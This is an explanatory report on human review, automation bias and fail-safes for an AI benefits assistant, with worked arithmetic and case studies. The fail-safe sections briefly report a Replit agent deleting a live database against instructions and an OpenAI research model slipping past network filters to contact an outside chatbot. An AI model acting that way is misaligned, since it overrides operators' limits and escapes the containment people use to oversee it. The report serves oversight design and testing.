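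Reviewers can drift from approving every decision to checking only the unusual ones, without anyone formally deciding on the change. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes a study in which experienced users let a programming agent work for long periods instead of approving each step, and interrupted more often when something seemed unusual. That may be sensible for code, which a programmer can undo. A caseworker who accepts most refusals at a glance and opens only the odd-looking files has made a similar change, even though the agency's manual still describes a human decision on every application.

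### The errors that remain

Stated generally, the formula behind the earlier estimates of wrongful refusals is

surviving error rate = system error rate × (1 − catch rate).

Suppose the assistant wrongly recommends refusal in 1% of all 200,000 applications, or 2,000 a year. (The earlier examples applied the 1% only to the 120,000 eligible applicants.) If caseworkers catch 70% of these errors, the surviving rate is

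0.01 × (1 − 0.70) = 0.003, or 0.3%.

That is 600 wrongful refusals a year, against a limit of 200. To meet the limit at the same catch rate, the assistant's own error rate must be at most 0.001 ÷ 0.30 = 0.33%. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 898 applications with no wrong refusal recommendation, by the earlier sample-size formula, instead of the 2,995 needed to show a rate of at most 0.1%.

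This calculation is optimistic, partly because the catch rate is an estimate too. If caseworkers caught 70 of 100 errors in a test, the 95% interval for the catch rate is about 60% to 79%. At 60%, the 1% error rate would leave 800 wrongful refusals. To be safe at that catch rate, the assistant could err in only 0.25% of applications, and the agency would need 1,197 failure-free cases instead of 898.

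A bigger problem is that a single catch rate hides the difference between obvious and plausible errors. For example, half of the 2,000 errors might be obvious and half plausible, with caseworkers catching 95% of the obvious ones and 45% of the plausible ones. The average catch rate would be 70%, and 50 + 550 = 600 errors would survive. If the supplier then fixed every obvious error, the assistant's error rate would halve, and the formula with the old catch rate would give 300 wrongful refusals. There would still be 550, because caseworkers tend to miss the errors that remain. The agency therefore has to measure the catch rate again whenever the model changes.

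In its comment to NIST, Princeton University suggests that an agent with 90% accuracy may be suitable for work with a human in the loop but inadequate for full automation. Whether that holds for benefits depends on the share of errors that caseworkers catch. At 90% accuracy, the assistant would make 20,000 errors a year. If only a tenth of them were wrongful refusals, caseworkers would have to catch 90% of those to meet the limit.

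### Wrong advice in experiments

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion*.

The experiment closest to the benefits assistant took place in Los Angeles in 2025. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, gave 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations 45 multiple-choice questions about food assistance. A control group of 31 answered unaided, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question. The researchers chose in advance which suggestions would be wrong, varying the chatbot's accuracy from 53% to 100%.

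The researchers had made the questions difficult, and the control group got 49% right. Caseworkers averaged 76% with the best chatbots, which were at least 96% accurate, and 57% with the worst, so even poor advice helped on average. But caseworkers were much less accurate on questions where the chatbot's suggestion was wrong. On the easy questions, where the control group did best, wrong suggestions cut accuracy by two-thirds. Many caseworkers who would have answered correctly on their own accepted the wrong answer.

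These caseworkers help people apply for several programmes and don't decide claims, so specialists at the benefits agency might be misled less often. The caseworkers also had no case file to check the answer against. Still, the result suggests that knowing the rule doesn't ensure that a caseworker will catch an error.

Doctors are also vulnerable to automation bias, even after training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. All had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received error-free recommendations, and the rest received recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's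 *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The group with the errors scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). Because only half the cases contained an error, the loss on those cases was probably nearer 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the physicians would have done better alone. It also had no untrained group, and the training may have prevented a larger loss.

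Experienced reviewers seem to catch more of a system's errors, but not enough to rely on. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong rather than right, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The review cautions against applying these figures directly to practice because the AI was simulated.

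In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), community health workers facing situations with little ambiguity followed 84.7% of a chatbot's correct answers and 58.7% of its incorrect ones. They could tell the difference to some extent, but a reviewer who accepts more than half of the incorrect answers is a weak safeguard.

### Errors with a convincing source

Suppliers often add citations so that people can check an answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested how physicians use them. Working on their own, 46 physicians each answered 16 questions about skin conditions. They then saw an AI system's answer to each question with the texts it cited, judged whether each text supported that answer, and could change their own answer.

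With the AI, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their own errors and abandoned 23 correct answers. In 48 decisions, the physician had been right and the AI was wrong. Of these, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) when they thought that none of the citations supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 (35%) when at least one seemed to support it.

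These are small numbers, and the researchers didn't assign good and bad citations at random, so the questions with convincing citations may simply have been harder. The difference is still large enough to matter when designing a test. If the benefits assistant cites a real rule that doesn't apply to the applicant, a caseworker may recognise the rule and not check whether it applies. A test that contains only crude errors, such as a refusal with no reason, would make caseworkers look much better at review than they are.

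### Rare errors and routine approval

Some of the highest rates of human approval come from coding agents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of requests for permission to run a command or change a file. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97% by August.

Most of the commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate does not by itself mean that people are careless. High agreement between caseworkers and the assistant is equally ambiguous. If the assistant is right 99% of the time, a caseworker who agrees with 97% of its recommendations is overturning some correct ones and may also be accepting every wrong one.

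To measure directly how often reviewers catch dangerous commands, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task through a research vendor. During each session, Anthropic replaced one ordinary permission request on screen with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. They rejected the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

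The company used this study to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check. The testers were not working on their own projects, where they would have had more to lose, and a caseworker spends longer on a file than a programmer spends on a permission request. The 13.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how caseworkers would perform, but the decline during the session is a good reason to test them late in the day as well as in the morning.

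Rare errors are harder to catch, even when people are looking for them. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search cluttered images for target objects. They missed about 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and about 30% when only one in a hundred did. At an error rate of 1%, one of the agency's caseworkers who decides 20 files a day sees one wrongful refusal recommendation a week. If the supplier reduces the rate to 0.33%, the caseworker sees one every three weeks and may become worse at noticing them.

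### Good advice that people lose

A person can also make a good system perform badly. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them to name possible conditions and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models. A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

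The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group did better. The models chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time on their own, while people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out some of the information the model needed. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, but users often failed to pick it from the suggestions. Simulated users scored higher than people did, and their scores were only weakly related to the human results.

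The models in that study are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. But if the agency ever lets applicants ask the assistant whether they qualify, it has to test the assistant with real people who may not know which details matter, rather than rely on its score with complete files or simulated applicants.

Gosciak and colleagues found a similar loss among caseworkers. When the chatbot's accuracy rose above about 80%, the caseworkers' accuracy did not keep pace. On hard questions, a chatbot that was always right raised their accuracy from 22% to 65%, although they could have scored 100% by copying it. Warning caseworkers only about AI errors may make this worse, so a test should also count how often they reject correct recommendations.

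### Breast screening in Sweden

The best evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,934 women randomly assigned to AI-supported screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram.

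In the AI group, the software marked suspicious areas and gave each examination a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. The AI-supported method detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for the standard method, and both correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. With AI support, radiologists had 44% less reading to do, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

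The trial's main measure was interval cancer, which is cancer diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one. There were 1.55 cases per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. That difference could be due to chance, but the result showed that the AI method was not worse by more than the 20% margin the researchers had set beforehand.

MASAI is consistent with the experiments with wrong advice, because it measured the whole process and not how often radiologists resisted a wrong mark. They may well have missed some wrong marks, but the process succeeded because the AI was good enough and a radiologist still read every examination. The researchers also followed the women for two years to find errors that everyone had missed at the time. The benefits agency could copy MASAI's division of labour by having two caseworkers decide the applications with the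 highest risk of a wrongful refusal and one decide the rest. Under the agency's plan, experts re-decide a sample of refusals each month, which would take the place of the two-year follow-up.

### Measuring the catch rate

The agency can measure how often reviewers catch errors by planting wrong recommendations among normal ones. The test files can be old applications that experts have already labelled, with new names and dates. The planted errors should be ones the assistant made on such files, shown with the explanations it wrote, because errors that staff invent are likely to be easier to spot. The software has to intercept the reviewer's decision on a test file before it triggers a letter or a payment.

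Most of the design effort goes into keeping the work ordinary. If 30 caseworkers each decide 20 files a day, and one file in 100 contains a planted error, the agency gets six results a day and needs 50 working days to collect 300. Planting errors in one file out of 20 would cut this to ten days, but caseworkers would see errors far more often than in normal work and would probably catch more of them. Caseworkers should also keep their usual targets, interruptions and afternoon backlog, because a test in a quiet room with six files and plenty of time would measure their best performance.

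If caseworkers catch 210 of the 300 errors, the catch rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of roughly 65% to 75%. The uncertainty is larger than this interval suggests because each caseworker contributes about ten results and some catch more errors than others. The agency should report how much the catch rate varies between caseworkers, and the rate for each type of error. A catch should count only if the caseworker changes the outcome, since a note in the file doesn't help an applicant who is still refused.

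A second group of caseworkers should decide the same files without seeing a recommendation, and the experts who grade the decisions should not know which group made them. If unaided caseworkers correctly approve 90% of the applicants and those shown the wrong recommendation approve 70%, the recommendation caused the 20-point difference by misleading caseworkers who would otherwise have been right. If the unaided group also approves only 70%, the files themselves are hard to judge, and a warning about automation bias won't help much.

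One test before release isn't enough, because reviewers may trust the system more after months of good recommendations. The agency could repeat the test after one month, three months and six months, and then continue with a few planted errors a week. Reviewers should know that the agency plants errors, but not when. Knowing this will probably make them more alert, so the measured catch rate applies only while the agency keeps planting errors.

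The meeting tool doesn't need any of this, because the chair can usually recognise an invented decision from memory. If the agency has doubts, it can add one false decision to each of five drafts and count how many the chairs remove before the drafts go out.

### What European and Canadian rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people who oversee them can understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also enable these people to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output, particularly when the system makes recommendations for human decisions. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

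Reviewers can be aware that the system makes errors and still miss them. The physicians in Pakistan had trained in evaluating AI output and still followed wrong advice. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Alexandra Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology argued that users need guidance on when to override a recommendation, which is more specific than a general warning. Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate, so a provider could point to a training module and an on-screen warning without knowing whether either helps. The agency can set its own minimum catch rate in the testing plan.

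The article sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. At least two people must normally verify an identification separately before anyone acts on it. If each reviewer independently caught 70% of errors, together they would catch 91%. They will catch fewer if they find the same errors plausible.

For systems at Levels III and IV, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2023 directive requires that a human make the final decision and that people be able to intervene at specific points in the process. For training, it requires written documentation at Level II, a completed course at Level III, and recurring courses with proof of completion at Level IV.

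But the directive's testing requirements cover the data, the model and the outcomes, not how many errors the officer catches. A caseworker who took the course and then accepted every recommendation would appear to satisfy the human-decision rule. Monitoring of outcomes might reveal the problem, but only after some applicants had lost their benefits.

### Can human review make a bad system look acceptable?

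In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what such policies expect of them, so the policies legitimize faulty systems without fixing them. The policies can also shift blame. When an eligible person loses benefits, the supplier can say the assistant only advised, and the agency can say a caseworker decided. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* uses the 93% acceptance rate to make a related criticism of approval requests in coding agents.

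Green proposes that an agency should first justify using the algorithm at all, and then produce evidence that its form of oversight works. That seems right for the highest tier. An agency that hasn't measured its catch rate should therefore enter zero in the formula, so the assistant has to meet the limit of one in 1,000 by itself. The criticism is less convincing as an argument for removing the caseworker. A reviewer who catches only 40% of 2,000 wrongful refusals still helps 800 people, and someone has to hear applicants whose circumstances don't fit the form.

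One common suggestion for helping reviewers catch errors is to have them record their own answer before they see the AI's. The physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues did this and still gave up correct answers. Participants in *Confirmation bias* (2025) also made a first guess, then moved towards the AI's answer, with no overall gain in accuracy. They moved less when the AI was wrong, and in those cases participants who saw arguments along with the answer were more accurate.

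*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers. It also reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to check. A link to the exact page of the medical report may therefore help reviewers more than another paragraph of reasoning.

Warnings on individual cases look more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate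 the effects of the two cues, and a green light could make physicians more likely to accept a mistake that all the models share.

An automated check can also block an error instead of just warning about it. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check stopped 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), and the human testers caught only six of the 116 it missed. Using both would have stopped 89.6%, slightly less than the 90.5% expected if their misses were independent. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems. For the benefits agency, a program that checks whether the cited rule exists and whether every page of the file was readable would let caseworkers concentrate on judgement.

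The most thorough change is to stop the assistant from recommending refusal. It would still recommend approval when the evidence is clear, but would pass every other file to a caseworker without a recommendation. About 80,000 ineligible applicants would then need a full human decision, far more than the plan's 15% limit on referrals allows, so the agency would lose much of the time it hoped to save. Caseworkers might also learn that a missing recommendation usually means refusal. If only 2,000 of those 82,000 files came from eligible people, that assumption would be right 98% of the time. The agency could weaken this signal by also withholding the recommendation from a random share of the clear approvals, which would let it keep comparing aided decisions with unaided ones.

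## Fail-safes: stopping, handing over and falling back

A caseworker reviews recommendations one file at a time. If a software update makes the assistant misread every letter from one group of hospitals, hundreds of files could go wrong before anyone notices the pattern. The agency therefore also needs fail-safes, mechanisms that put the system in a harmless state when something goes wrong.

A fail-safe has four parts: the trigger that sets it off, the action that the software or a person then takes, the safe condition that the action should produce, and the recovery to normal work. Suppose the assistant's database of legal rules stops responding. The software detects the failure, withholds all recommendations, and leaves caseworkers to decide files unaided. Once the database is back, somebody has to find the recommendations that the assistant made with incomplete rules and send those files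 back to caseworkers. If the agency forgets this last step, some eligible people will go without money even though the software stopped as intended.

Recovery matters even more for AI agents that can change records. Rabanser and colleagues mention a Replit programming assistant that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. Stopping the system after such a deletion does little good, but a backup copy lets operators restore the data. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, recommends also testing systems that act on their surroundings for recoverability and governability.

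### What should set off a stop

The table gives example triggers for the benefits assistant.

| Trigger | Example | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | The assistant is less than 95% sure | Refer that file to a reviewer |
| Input outside the intended use | Someone uploads a claim for a widow's pension | Withhold the recommendation |
| Unusual error or spending rate | Refusals jump, or computing costs triple in a day | Pause the assistant and alert the supplier |
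| Loss of contact | The rules database or the monitoring software is silent for a minute | Pause until the connection returns |
| Human stop | A supervisor sees three absurd recommendations in a row | Pause in that office, then check the others |

The first trigger depends on the assistant's judgement, so it misses errors the assistant makes with high confidence. The others can run in separate software. A draft European standard on record-keeping, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, lists events that such software could monitor, including changes in accuracy, resource use, security status and data quality. Its definition of an event also covers an expected change that doesn't happen, such as a missing hourly signal from the scanner.

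Triggers based on rates can miss problems that affect small groups. Suppose the assistant handles 800 applications a day and normally recommends refusal for 320 of them. Chance alone would give a standard deviation of about 14, so an alarm set at three standard deviations would sound above 362 refusals or below 278, with less than one false alarm a year. But if the assistant began refusing all ten daily applicants from one hospital, the total would rise by ten at most and the alarm would not sound. The agency also needs to count refusals for each hospital and type of illness, over weeks rather than days.

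More triggers also mean more false alarms. If five independent triggers each have a 1% chance of a false alarm per day, they would stop the assistant needlessly on about 12 of 250 working days. Staff would probably start to ignore the alarms or ask the supplier to switch some triggers off.

### A waiting file and a moving car

For most benefits applications, the safe fallback is to hold the file for a caseworker, since a day's delay does little harm and nothing irreversible happens in the meantime. A moving car can't simply stop where it is, because it may be on a railway crossing or in front of a fire station. It has to keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over, using the same sensors and software that may be causing the trouble. Aviation and nuclear engineers often design safe modes for when uncertainty passes a threshold, as Rabanser and colleagues note, but an aircraft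 in such a mode still has to fly.

The chosen safe condition can also be wrong for a few cases in a queue where most can wait. A terminally ill applicant can't wait ten weeks for a reviewer, so the agency should send that file straight to a caseworker during any stop.

American and European rules leave this choice to the organisation. OMB requires agencies to give high-impact AI "an appropriate fail-safe that minimizes the risk of significant harm", but only when practicable and consistent with the agency's existing practices. In a footnote, OMB doesn't require a person to approve the action when the AI is itself a safety mechanism that must act at once to prevent harm, because waiting would defeat its purpose. The agency must still decide who oversees the mechanism and who is accountable for it. OMB also tells agencies to have a plan for discontinuing high-impact AI that performs poorly.

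Once the EU AI Act's rules on high-risk systems apply, Article 14 requires that people be able to stop such a system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Backup or fail-safe plans are optional under Article 15, which lists them as one form of the technical redundancy that providers may use to achieve robustness. Neither provision sets how fast a stop must work or how much work staff must be able to do afterwards, so the agency has to put both figures in its own testing plan.

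### Setting the referral threshold

The mildest fail-safe is to hand a single file to a reviewer whenever the assistant's confidence on it is below a threshold chosen by the agency. The table uses assumed figures for 200,000 applications and counts wrong recommendations of every kind. It allows 20 minutes per referral and 1,650 working hours a year per reviewer.

| Refer below | Referrals a year | Wrong recommendations left | Reviewers needed |
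|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 0 | 6,240 | 0 |
| 80% | 10,000 (5%) | 3,240 | 2 |
| 95% | 30,000 (15%) | 1,240 | 6 |
| 99% | 80,000 (40%) | 240 | 16 |

At the 95% threshold, referrals are exactly at the agency's limit of 15%. Reviewing 30,000 referrals at 20 minutes each takes 10,000 hours, the work of about six full-time reviewers.

Each step up the table takes more reviewer time per error removed. Raising the threshold from 80% to 95% adds 20,000 referrals and removes 2,000 errors, so reviewers spend 3.3 hours on each error removed. Raising it to 99% adds another 50,000 referrals and removes 1,000 more errors, at almost 17 hours each. That would be a lot of work to prevent a small overpayment, but it may be worthwhile if the error would leave a disabled person without an income for months. The agency could therefore use a 99% threshold for refusals and a lower one for approvals.

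This assumes that the assistant's confidence is well calibrated. Suppose it reports an average confidence of 98% for the 50,000 files between 95% and 99%, but is right about only 90% of them. Those files contain 5,000 errors instead of 1,000, and the errors that get past the 95% threshold rise from 1,240 to 5,240. The referral rate stays at 15%, so anyone watching only the referrals would miss the increase in errors.

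The usual summary score might not reveal the problem either. Rabanser and colleagues calculate calibration as

1 − Σ (*n*ᵦ ÷ *N*) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|,

where *n*ᵦ is the number of cases in a confidence band and *N* is the total. Here a quarter of the files are off by 8 points and the rest are right, so the score is 1 − 0.25 × 0.08 = 0.98 out of 1. That looks excellent for an assistant with four times the expected errors above its threshold. The agency should ask for the accuracy in each band.

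Underconfidence wastes reviewers' time. If the assistant reports 90% confidence on files that it gets right 99% of the time, reviewers will read about a hundred of them to find one error.

Poor calibration is fixable if the assistant still has good discrimination. The agency can run labelled files through the assistant, count the errors above each confidence score, and set the threshold from those results. Rabanser and colleagues measure discrimination by pairing every success with every failure and counting how often the success has the higher confidence. A result near 50% means the scores are no better than chance, so no threshold will help much.

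### A surge of referrals

Six reviewers who each finish 20 files a day can handle 120, which is exactly the number that arrives at a 15% referral rate. Suppose a new application form causes the assistant to refer 45% of files for ten working days. The reviewers then receive 360 files a day and fall behind by 240 a day, so 2,400 people are waiting when the supplier fixes the fault. Even after the rate returns to 15%, the backlog doesn't shrink, because new referrals take up all the reviewers' time.

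With eight reviewers, the backlog would reach 2,000 files, then fall by 40 a day, and still take 50 working days, or ten weeks, to clear. A manager's quickest remedy would be to lower the threshold, but that would return to the assistant the files it has the most difficulty with. The plan should rule this out in advance and provide a better option, such as moving caseworkers from other offices when the queue passes 600 files.

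Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had this kind of surge in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. A substation fire cut power to about 30% of the city, and the traffic lights there went dark. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) says that a team of "fleet response" agents answers these requests. Because so many signals were dark, many requests came at once, and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

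Such a team can fall behind quickly. If each car in a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 sends one request an hour and each answer takes a minute, 17 people can keep up. If each car sends a request every six minutes, the company needs 167 people. A car waiting at a junction also slows traffic, which leaves other cars stuck near dark signals and probably produces more requests.

SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that more than 1,500 of the robotaxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, and that people had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The surge also overloaded and slowed the hotline that police and firefighters use to reach the company and get stalled cars cleared.

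The software in each car may have worked roughly as its designers intended. Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars (Fortune, 2025). Stopping to ask for help is a sensible fail-safe for one car that cannot handle a situation, but when a whole fleet did so on the same evening, stopping no longer provided the safe condition that each car's fail-safe depended on.

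A test of one car at one dark signal would not have found this. The failures also had a common cause, which engineers look for because it can defeat several safeguards at once. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage knocked out mobile phone networks as well as traffic signals. A car that loses contact can't get help from remote staff, however many are on duty. Some robotaxis also blocked one another. Stanford CIS points out that staff might have to free certain cars before others, which is hard when remote assistance handles each car separately.

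Waymo says it set up the confirmation requests as a precaution in its early deployment, that they worked in smaller outages, and that it is now changing them to suit its larger fleet. The cars will get more information about outages so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This resembles lowering a confidence threshold, since it reduces requests by relying on the software more often. To support the change, Waymo notes that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But this figure counts only successes, and people may have confirmed some of the crossings, so it doesn't measure the error rate of a car that decides alone.

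At a hearing in March, Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how many remote operators it has for each car, or when it would increase its capacity. Without that ratio, outsiders can't work out how large a surge the fleet could handle. A public agency should insist on that number before it approves such a system. It should also ask how long the queue must get before the company stops accepting new trips. Waymo eventually paused the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back in waves, but by then many were already stuck.

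### How long a stop takes

The time needed to halt an AI system is the total time it takes to notice the problem, decide to stop, and carry out the decision. OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows how much the lengths of these steps can differ.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes a rule for the most serious alerts from the monitors that watch its models in training. The company pages its safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, which avoids a long argument about whether the evidence is good enough to stop.

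On 20 September, a research model used a gap in the network filters to contact an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. Under the August rule, a person should have stopped it about two hours earlier. Luo (2026), in the Chinese-language article *小螺号｜OpenAI呼吁“踩刹车”背后*, reports that the team was confused about whether to pause. People who expect an automatic shutdown may not realise, when it fails, that they must decide whether to stop the run.

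OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it fixed the gap. Its November account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, describes the new safeguards. According to EconoTimes' summary, *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the system now alerts security staff and pauses the work automatically if a research model reaches the internet. A central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt a job.

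OpenAI's *Control Room* reports that this system also stops model output if the system itself goes down. Train brakes work the same way, closing when they lose air pressure. This design prevents anyone from running a model for hours with a broken halt control. The drawback is that an ordinary software fault can interrupt research across the company. For a laboratory, this tradeoff seems worthwhile, since an interrupted experiment can usually resume the next day.

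The 35 seconds cover only the third interval. If the system had worked that fast in September and somebody had given the order as soon as they acknowledged the alert, the episode would have lasted about 19 minutes, nearly all of it before the order.

The benefits assistant handles about 100 applications an hour, so if stopping it takes 35 seconds, one more recommendation gets through, and if stopping it takes two and a half hours, 250 do. But if the agency finds a fault only through its monthly sample of refusals, the assistant could process more than 16,000 applications before the fault is found. The agency would do more good by spending money on earlier detection than on a faster stop button.

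### Testing the fail-safes

Testers can check each trigger by causing the fault it should detect. In a separate copy of the assistant, they might disconnect the rules database, submit claims for a different benefit, or replace the model with a dummy that refuses everyone. They should also try subtler faults, such as a database that answers after 50 seconds or returns last year's rules, because software can recognise a complete loss of contact more easily than an outdated answer that looks normal.

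Rabanser and colleagues measure fault tolerance by dividing a system's accuracy with injected faults by its accuracy without them. If the assistant's accuracy falls from 95% to 90%, it scores about 0.95. This is a good measure of how well a system keeps working, but it can reward the wrong behaviour in a fail-safe test. An assistant that has lost the legal rules and guesses correctly would score well, although it should have withheld its recommendation. For each fault, the plan should state whether the assistant should retry, refer the file or stop, and the testers should count how often it does so.

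Injected faults test the software, but in the September incident people were also unsure what to do. Unannounced stop drills test whether staff know how to respond. Staff know that drills happen, but only the drill leader knows the date. The leader sends a false alarm to the duty officer or injects a fault into one office's copy of the software, then records when the alert appears, when someone decides to stop, and when the last recommendation disappears from caseworkers' screens. Recommendations already on screen are easy to forget because they remain there after the model stops.

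A drill should sometimes remove something staff would normally rely on. For example, the duty officer might be on holiday, or the phone system might fail along with the database. The San Francisco outage suggests a larger drill in which every office refers half of its files on the same morning. Running that drill with real applicants would cause the harm it is meant to prevent, so the agency should give reviewers only a few hours' worth of old files, then calculate how the queue would grow.

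A handful of drills provides little evidence of how reliable a stop is. By the same arithmetic as for test cases, ten successful drills in a row rule out only a failure rate above about 26%, with 95% confidence. Showing that the stop meets the lowest safety level in the industrial standard described earlier, fewer than one failure in 10 demands, would take 29 successful drills in a row. The agency can test the halt command automatically every night on the copy. This gives 299 results in ten months, which, if all succeed, rule out a failure rate above one in 100. The agency can then use perhaps four drills a year to find out where people hesitate.

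Anyone on duty should be able to stop the assistant without a manager's permission or fear of blame for a false alarm. Restarting it should have to meet a stricter standard, set as part of the release decision.

For the meeting tool, a fail-safe can be as simple as switching it off and having the chair write the summary, and testing this once is enough.

### Can the staff still do the work?

The fallback is the process for doing the work when the assistant is stopped. Suppose 40 caseworkers each decide 20 applications a day with the assistant and 12 without it. If the agency stops the assistant, they decide 480 of the 800 daily applications and leave 320, so a five-day stop creates a backlog of 1,600. To keep up indefinitely without the assistant, the agency would need 67 caseworkers, 27 more than it has, and it probably adopted the assistant to avoid employing those extra people.

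The speed of 12 files a day is also a guess until the agency measures it. One office should work without the assistant for a week before release, and again at least once a year afterwards, while experts check a sample of the office's decisions for errors. The first week gives a baseline, but it can't show how well staff will do after two years of reading the assistant's recommendations.

Medicine offers some evidence on that. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. The share of these colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from about 28% to about 22%.

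The researchers didn't assign the examinations at random, so the patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed. Three months is a short time to lose a skill, so part of the fall could be a loss of attention that returns with practice. Loss of either skill or attention would harm patients on the first day without AI, so the distinction matters less for a fallback.

The agency can keep all its caseworkers in practice by giving them one file in 20 without a recommendation. Those 40 files a day would take 3.3 caseworkers instead of 2, but they would also provide a current measure of the manual error rate. New recruits need more practice, because some will never have decided a case alone. They could spend their first three months without the assistant.

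### When stopping does harm

Exceeding the release limit of one wrongful refusal per 1,000 applications is a poor trigger for stopping the assistant completely. In the earlier example, caseworkers on their own wrongly refused five in 1,000. If a fault raises the rate with the assistant from one to two in 1,000, a full stop would increase wrongful refusals from 1.6 a day to 4 and create a backlog. Above one in 1,000, the agency should investigate and restrict the assistant. It should switch the assistant off for everyone only when the rate approaches the caseworkers' own rate, or when nobody can tell how bad the fault is.

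The agency can often avoid the choice with a partial stop. If the assistant misreads letters from one hospital, the agency can withhold recommendations on those files and keep the rest. If it refuses too many people across all groups, the agency can block its refusals and still show its approvals. The supplier has to build and test these partial stops before release, because improvising them during an incident creates new faults.

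To guide the choice between the options, the plan can include estimates, for each hazard, of how many people would suffer, and how badly, in an hour of continued operation and in an hour of stopping. The comparison should reflect the actual state of the fallback that day. Stopping may be safe on a quiet day but not during a flu outbreak, when a third of the caseworkers are at home. The comparison should also allow for uncertainty about the fault. OpenAI's rule of pausing unless someone can disprove the alarm suits a research run, where a needless pause mostly wastes time and money. If an AI system helped to dispatch ambulances, every false alarm under the same rule could lead to deaths. A better first action might be to let dispatchers take over call by call while the system keeps running in the background.

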